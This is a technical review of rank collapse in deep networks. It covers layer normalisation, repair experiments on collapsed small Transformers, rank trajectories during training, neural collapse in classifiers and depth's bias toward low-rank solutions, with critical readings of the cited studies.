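Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of each token's activations and divides by their standard deviation. In *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, Cirrincione (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, this preserves the tokens' exact affine rank, which is the number of dimensions they span once one token is taken as the origin. Under those conditions, layer normalisation therefore neither causes nor repairs rank collapse.

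In BERT, the measured rank stayed near 64 through all 12 layers with skip connections, but fell from 64 to 1 by layer 6 without them. Cirrincione also proves that attention with a skip connection strictly raises the rank for "almost every" input that lacks full rank. This theorem is weaker than it seems, because inputs without full rank form a set of measure zero, which a statement about almost every input can ignore.

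As with hidden units, neither exact rank nor a count of singular values above a cutoff reliably shows whether tokens have merged. Suppose 64 tokens share a vector of length 1, and each adds its own orthogonal part of length 0.01. The cosine between any two tokens is 0.9999. The largest singular value is about 8 and the others are 0.01. Cirrincione's test of layer normalisation uses a cutoff of a thousandth of the largest singular value, which would still count all 64. A stable count of 64 in BERT therefore doesn't rule out a severe loss of effective rank. Cirrincione leaves open how effective rank changes during training.

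### Trying to repair a collapsed Transformer

In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) collapsed small language models during training and then tried to repair them. The models had 12 or 24 blocks, a width of 128 and 9 to 11 million parameters. Each block multiplied its skip connection by a factor α, which was 1 for the first 1,500 steps and then fell to 0.02 by step 3,000. They counted a network as collapsed when the stable rank of its last block, with the mean token subtracted, stayed below 1.5.

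Eight networks in the main experiment settled into this state. Their loss was 1.7 to 1.9 nats above that of healthy networks, so the probability they gave to the correct token was about six times lower on a geometric average. This loss was close to that of a model that ignores the text and predicts each token by its overall frequency. Their attention was nearly uniform.

One experiment continued training from each saved network with an added loss term meant to push the tokens apart. The first term rewarded a higher rank, but its gradient fades as the rank approaches 1. The second, a hinge, keeps a gradient of constant size near collapse. Each was tested at two strengths, and a penalty on the cosine between tokens was tested as a fifth treatment. All five treatments failed in all eight networks, and again in a repetition with ten new networks.

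| Treatment of the collapsed network | Networks whose rank recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 |
| Each of the five added losses | 0 of 8 |
| Skip set to 0.1 at once | 2 of 8 |
| Skip set to 0.3 at once | 7 of 8 |
| Skip set to 0.6 at once | 8 of 8 |
| Skip set to 0.3 after 500 more steps | 2 of 8 |
| Skip set to 0.3 after 1,500 more steps | 3 of 8 |
| Skip set to 0.3 after 3,000 more steps | 1 of 8 |
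| Skip raised gradually to 1 | 8 of 8 |

The hinge failed because the gradients didn't reach the weights that had to change. In 17 of the 18 collapsed networks from both rounds, the ordinary loss gave the query and key weights of every block a gradient below 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. Noci and colleagues derived this effect for untrained networks. The hinge's gradient was large in the first block but almost absent in the last. It restored some variety near the input, but the later blocks averaged it away. The hinge's gradient was about 9% as large as that of the ordinary loss, and 31% at the higher setting. Even at ten times the basic strength, and exempt from the usual limit on gradient size, the hinge repaired nothing.

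Raising the skip factor α immediately reopened the route for gradients without changing any weights. When α rose gradually to 1, all 18 networks recovered their rank, but only at values far above the 0.02 to 0.03 where collapse had begun. The 12-block networks recovered at values from 0.25 to 1, and the 24-block networks only at 1. The time that a gradual return takes doesn't fully explain this gap, because an immediate switch to 0.1, where every network had been healthy on the way down, rescued only two of eight. Waiting also made recovery less likely, for reasons that Hofmann and Mäder did not identify.

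The rank recovered more fully than the model's performance. All 42 networks that recovered their rank after a skip connection was restored still had a loss 0.21 to 0.56 nats higher than a healthy network's at the same step. They had lost training time while collapsed, which may explain part of the gap.

In a second experiment, Hofmann and Mäder left the skip connections intact and multiplied the learning rate by 16 for 200 updates. The rank collapsed within ten updates, but gradients still reached the query and key weights, and all eight networks recovered their rank without treatment. Their final loss was still 0.86 to 1.04 nats higher than that of copies trained normally. At 32 times the learning rate, no network recovered within 4,000 steps. At 16 times the rate, the initial gap in loss was a good predictor of how quickly the networks recovered, but the size of the query and key gradients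 was not.

These experiments provide little evidence about how often large models collapse. A skip factor of 0.02 almost removes the skip, and at 0.03 all the 12-block networks stayed healthy. With the skips intact, neither much stronger weight decay nor initial weights up to 16 times larger caused a lasting collapse. The models were also less than a hundredth the size of even a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, and all were trained on a single stream of text.

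## How correlation changes during training and when low rank helps

The formulas for the growth of R and the merging of inputs apply to random weights, which training changes. A trained network may have escaped the initial collapse, stayed in it, or lost directions later for other reasons. A single measurement at the end of training can't distinguish these cases, so recent studies track rank from the first update onward.

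### Four histories of rank

Gowda and Mittal trained 4,084 small networks on an artificial task. Each network had to learn from 32 examples how a fixed matrix of known rank, from 1 to 64, converts 64 random numbers into 64 target numbers. The runs varied in depth, activation function, optimiser and use of skip connections. At each logged point in training, Gowda and Mittal computed the stable rank of every layer's activations and kept the lowest value. They then sorted the runs into four classes.

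| Lowest stable rank of any layer | Runs | Share | Runs with final loss below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.5 throughout | 1,746 | 43% | 35% |
| Drops to 1.5 or less, then recovers | 187 | 5% | 83% |
| Drops to 1.5 or less and stays low | 1,045 | 26% | 41% |
| At most 1.05, with a final effective rank of at most 1.5 | 1,106 | 27% | 0.9% |

The contrast between 83% and 0.9% overstates how well rank predicts whether a run will succeed, because the classes depend on the final epoch, when the network has already succeeded or failed. A network that fits a target of rank 16 usually needs several strong directions in every layer, so a good fit tends to put a run in the recovering class. If a layer's activations lie on one line, later layers would have to bend that line into a curve through 32 points in many dimensions to fit the same target. Recovering runs also make up only 155 of the 1,206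 successes.

Gowda and Mittal therefore also classified 2,268 of the runs using only the first quarter of training. Of the 618 networks that had collapsed and begun to recover by then, 36% eventually succeeded, compared with 5% of the 930 that were still stuck. This comparison doesn't adjust for differences in set-up. Depth, activation function, architecture, optimiser and task rank together predict success with an AUC of 0.946, and adding the full history of rank raises it only to 0.966.

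The rank-one state came from the initial weights. Gowda and Mittal trained 2,268 configurations from three random seeds each, and 2,846 of the 6,804 runs ended in the rank-one class. All 2,846 already had a stable rank of at most 1.05 at the first logged epoch, after a single gradient step. Half of the grid started from rank-one weight matrices, which partly explains the high count, but 29% of the runs with PyTorch's default weights also ended in this class. Their formulas don't subtract means, so merged inputs lower the measured rank as much as correlated units do.

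Only 9% of the networks with skip connections fell into the rank-one class, compared with 44% of the plain nonlinear networks and 60% of the linear ones. Gowda and Mittal found practically no correlation between a network's lowest stable rank and the rank of the matrix it had to learn (0.008, p = 0.72). The collapse was equally severe for targets of rank 1 and rank 64, so it can't be an adaptation to the task.

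### Rank that falls while a network learns

Rank often falls as image classifiers learn. For example, Gowda and Mittal's convolutional network reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 despite a stable rank near 1. The average effective rank of its layers was 166 after the first pass through the data, when the network did no better than guessing, and 33 after 300 passes.

A network can keep a high rank because it has learned nothing. Of 192 plain convolutional networks, 18 kept a stable rank above 1.5 throughout training, and all 18 failed. These were 32-layer networks with a sine activation function, trained with SGD. Their gradients had vanished, so their weights barely changed and their rank stayed high.

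*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that the effective rank of activations falls sharply after a short initial period, in fully connected networks on MNIST and in ResNets on CIFAR-10. It fell faster and further in larger networks, by a factor of up to 300 in the largest fully connected one. The paper's measure of effective rank depends on the size of the weights and can fall to zero, so its values aren't comparable with those of the entropy-based measure.

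Rank can also fall suddenly late in training. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes a small example in which the rank of a layer's derivatives drops abruptly near the end of training. Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, found a similar drop in networks with six residual blocks and no attention. They generated sequences from a vocabulary of 16 tokens, with each token depending on the one before, replaced 15% of the tokens with a zero vector, and trained the networks to predict the missing ones. A token's influence on later tokens faded within about five steps in one dataset and about thirty in the other.

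| Effective rank after block | 0 (input) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 15.8 | 15.7 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| After training, short-memory data | 14.4 | 13.6 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The rank after block 3 stayed near 8 until step 8,000 of 10,000 and then fell to 3.4. With long-memory data, the rank stayed between about 8 and 11 in every layer. Haggi-Mani and Rish conclude that the network discards only information irrelevant to prediction.

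The experiment can't support that conclusion. Without attention, the network processes each position separately, and the loss counts only the masked positions, where the input is always the same zero vector. As Haggi-Mani and Rish point out, the best the network can do is predict the overall frequency of each token. The activations they measured belong to unmasked tokens, which never affect the loss, so the loss provided no information about which of their directions mattered. The experiment does show that a residual network can start with almost full rank at every depth and lose most of it during training, possibly as a side effect of weight changes made for another purpose.

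They also show that the choice of rows in the activation matrix can create an apparent collapse. When they averaged the activations over each sequence before computing the rank, the long-memory network seemed to compress its input by a factor of 6.5. The compression disappeared when they gave each position its own row. A few tokens fill most of each long-memory sequence, so the averages cluster regardless of what the network does.

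Some loss of rank during training comes more from the optimiser than from the task. Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks*, showed that SGD pushes weight matrices towards low rank when combined with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. The effect is stronger with smaller batches, higher learning rates or stronger decay. More damaging examples are the sudden rise of R that Chang and Lin found at high learning rates, and the Transformers that stayed collapsed after regaining most of their lost skip connection.

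### How many directions a classifier needs

A network that sorts images into K classes can do its job with K − 1 directions in its last hidden layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that networks approach this arrangement when training continues after they classify every training image correctly. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image datasets and described four changes, which they named neural collapse:

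- The activations of all training images in a class converge to the class mean.
- After subtraction of the overall mean, the class means become equally long and equally far apart, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two.
- The output weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

For K classes of equal size, the centred class means have K − 1 equally strong directions, so R = 1/(K − 1). With ten classes, a layer of 512 units then has nine effective units. With two classes, R = 1 and the single remaining direction encodes the class, as in the XOR network whose last hidden layer copies the output.

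With ten classes, neural collapse gives two images a centred cosine of 1 if they are in the same class and −1/9 if they are in different classes. In a deep random ReLU network, by contrast, inputs merge regardless of class, and the uncentred cosine of every pair approaches 1.

Neural collapse also takes much longer than fitting the training data. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, measured the ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between them. Networks trained with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, reached 100% training accuracy by the tenth pass through the data, but their ratio was still above 0.076 after 600 passes. Switching to a squared-error loss after 200 passes brought it below 0.01. Depth, width and weight decay affected when collapse happened, and too much or too little weight decay prevented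 it.

Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs improved as neural collapse progressed, though neither trend need have caused the other. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes several settings in which more collapse on the training data was accompanied by worse results on test images and when the network was reused for a new task. The result for new tasks makes sense because once all images of dogs share one vector, the layer has no information left about breed.

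### Contraction from layer to layer

Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated how fast the ratio of within-class to between-class variance falls from one layer to the next. Each layer of a trained linear network multiplies the ratio by the same factor, slightly below 1. Over L layers of width N, the total is approximately

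(ratio in the last layer) / (ratio at the input) ≈ e^{−aL/N}.

The number a depends on the data and the spread of the weights. It equals the number of examples per class divided by the strength of the differences between classes in the last layer. With a = 16, a network with 16 layers and 256 units per layer reduces the ratio to about 37% of its initial value. At large width, a depends on depth L and width N only through L/N, so doubling both does not change how much the ratio shrinks.

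L/N also controls how fast units become correlated in a random linear network, where labels play no part. On average, a random linear layer multiplies within-class and between-class variance by the same factor. The contraction that Gawade and colleagues describe comes from fitting the labels, which strengthens the directions that separate classes relative to the rest.

The law assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on whether they belong to the same class. This requires the class means to be equally spaced at every layer, which isn't true of real data. One test used four sampled classes and linear networks with 16 layers of 256 units, trained with noisy gradient steps. The decrease was slower in the first few layers and then followed the predicted factor.

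### Depth and low-rank solutions

In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (2021), Huh, Mobahi and colleagues proposed that deep networks generalise well partly because depth favours solutions of low rank. They found that deeper networks had activations of lower effective rank both before and after training, for several activation functions and optimisers. To test whether the initial weights alone explained this, they gave shallow linear networks initial weights with the same low-rank distribution as a 32-layer network's. The shallow networks still reached solutions of higher rank than the deep ones.

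This tendency helps only when the target has low rank. Huh and colleagues trained ReLU networks of various depths to reproduce linear functions of rank 1 to 64. Shallow networks fitted all of them perfectly, but the training loss rose with both depth and rank. They tried many training settings without removing the gap, but couldn't rule out that a better optimiser would. Very deep plain networks also start with collapsed activations, so that initial collapse, rather than a bias toward simple solutions, may have caused the failures.

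They tested the benefit by replacing each weight matrix with a product of several matrices, with no activation function between them. This makes the network deeper without changing which functions it can compute. On CIFAR-100, products of four matrices raised accuracy from 57.0% to 63.5%. On ImageNet, products of two matrices raised it by 1.8 points for an 8-layer network, 0.9 for 10 layers and 0.4 for 18, but lowered it for networks with 34 or more layers.

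Low rank may not be the reason for these gains. Penalizing effective rank in the loss and starting from low-rank weights each raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only 0.2 points, whereas using products of two matrices raised it by 4.2 points. The extra matrices also change the path that gradient descent takes, which could account for most of the improvement.

In the theory of *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022), an L2 penalty on the weights favours low-rank functions as depth goes to infinity, under a definition of rank suited to nonlinear functions. At a suitable finite depth, the learned function has about the same rank as the true one.

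Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, showed that depth has this effect even without a penalty. They analysed L linear layers acting on activations that training can set freely, so the outputs are a product of L + 1 matrices. Suppose the squared entries of each matrix add up to 1 and r directions share this total equally. Each singular value is then 1/√r, those of the product are r^{−(L+1)/2}, and the overall size of the outputs is

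√r · r^{−(L+1)/2} = r^{−L/2}.

Fewer directions therefore give larger outputs from weights of the same size. With ten classes and L = 4, using two directions gives outputs about 20 times as large as neural collapse, which uses nine. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, cross-entropy keeps falling as the outputs grow and the network becomes more confident, so the two-direction solution can have a lower training loss. But it distinguishes the classes less well, because it places the ten class means on a circle with neighbouring means 36 degrees apart, whereas neural collapse separates them by 96 degrees.

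Garrod and colleagues also found that small differences between directions grow early in training. In their model, a singular value a of the product initially grows at a rate proportional to a^{2L/(L+1)}. At L = 1 the exponent is 1, so all directions grow by the same percentage. At L = 4 it is 1.6, so a direction twice as strong as another grows about 1.5 times as fast in percentage terms. Large width counteracts this because the random weights of a wide network make all K − 1 directions start growing at nearly the same rate.

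In tests of the theory on ResNets with extra ReLU layers at the end, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the effective rank of the average outputs fell as more of these layers were added and generally rose as they were widened. Across 45 networks trained on MNIST, a lower rank generally went with worse results on test images. Nine directions are enough to separate ten classes, but training a deep network can compress the outputs into fewer, and the resulting harm to test results doesn't appear in the training loss.

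### Falling rank in trained image networks

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*, measured rank across the layers of six networks trained on ImageNet. They computed the derivatives of each layer's output with respect to a small patch of the image and counted the singular values above the rounding error. The count fell with depth in convolutional networks, Transformers and networks built from fully connected layers.

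The exact rank never rises with depth, because the chain rule gives a product of matrices, which can't have a higher rank than any of its factors. This holds for trained and random weights alike. Feng and colleagues also compared the trained networks with a random linear network of 50 layers, whose rank fell exponentially, and took the resemblance as confirmation that the same process was at work. But they didn't measure the six networks before training, so contraction produced by training could also explain the shape of the curve.

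In 2022 they also counted how many directions of the last hidden layer a network needs to keep 95% of its accuracy.

| Network | Units in the last hidden layer | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 131 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 149 |
| Swin-T (Transformer) | 768 | 344 |
| ViT-T (Transformer) | 192 | 109 |

The full networks classified between 70% and 81% of the images correctly, so most of the discarded directions contributed little. But 131 directions can't give 1,000 classes independent scores. Feng and colleagues could approximate ResNet-50's score for "hamster" by a fixed weighted sum of its scores for a few other classes, in which "broccoli" had a larger weight than "guinea pig". They expect such dependencies to hurt when the images differ from the training data, but didn't test this.

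### Telling the two kinds of low rank apart

A low rank after training can mean that the network discarded directions the task doesn't need, or that it had already lost directions before training began. The final value of R doesn't distinguish these cases, but other measurements on the same network do.

| Measurement | Lost before training | Discarded during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of deep layers before the first update | Already close to its final value | Much higher than its final value |
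| Rank after training on a task with more classes | Unchanged | Higher |
| Within-class variance relative to between-class variance, from layer to layer | Constant or rising | Falling |
| Accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the layer's activations | Falls with depth | Stays level or rises |

The variance ratio is informative because random ReLU layers erase differences between classes faster than differences within them. Suppose two images of the same class start 0.5 radians apart and two images of different classes start 1.5 radians apart. After 100 infinitely wide random layers, the second angle is only about 10% larger than the first. Neural collapse does the opposite, bringing images of the same class together while keeping the classes apart.

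*Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) plots the rank of each layer next to the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on that layer, for seven-layer networks trained on sentences. If rank falls while this accuracy stays high, the lost directions weren't needed for the task. The classifier should have limited training time or a penalty on large weights. Otherwise, in exact arithmetic, it could separate the classes using directions far too weak for the next layer to use.

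A fall in rank during training doesn't always help the task, so a high initial rank is not enough to show that a network compressed its activations for the task. When a large learning rate causes the fall, the accuracy of the linear classifier should drop along with the rank.

Changing the initial rank and training again is a more direct test. If the final rank returns to the same low value and accuracy doesn't improve, the starting weights weren't the cause of the low rank. Huh and colleagues' shallow networks behaved this way, since their final rank depended mainly on depth. If a higher initial rank improves training, as it did for Daneshmand and colleagues' 32-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, the original initialization had removed something the network needed.
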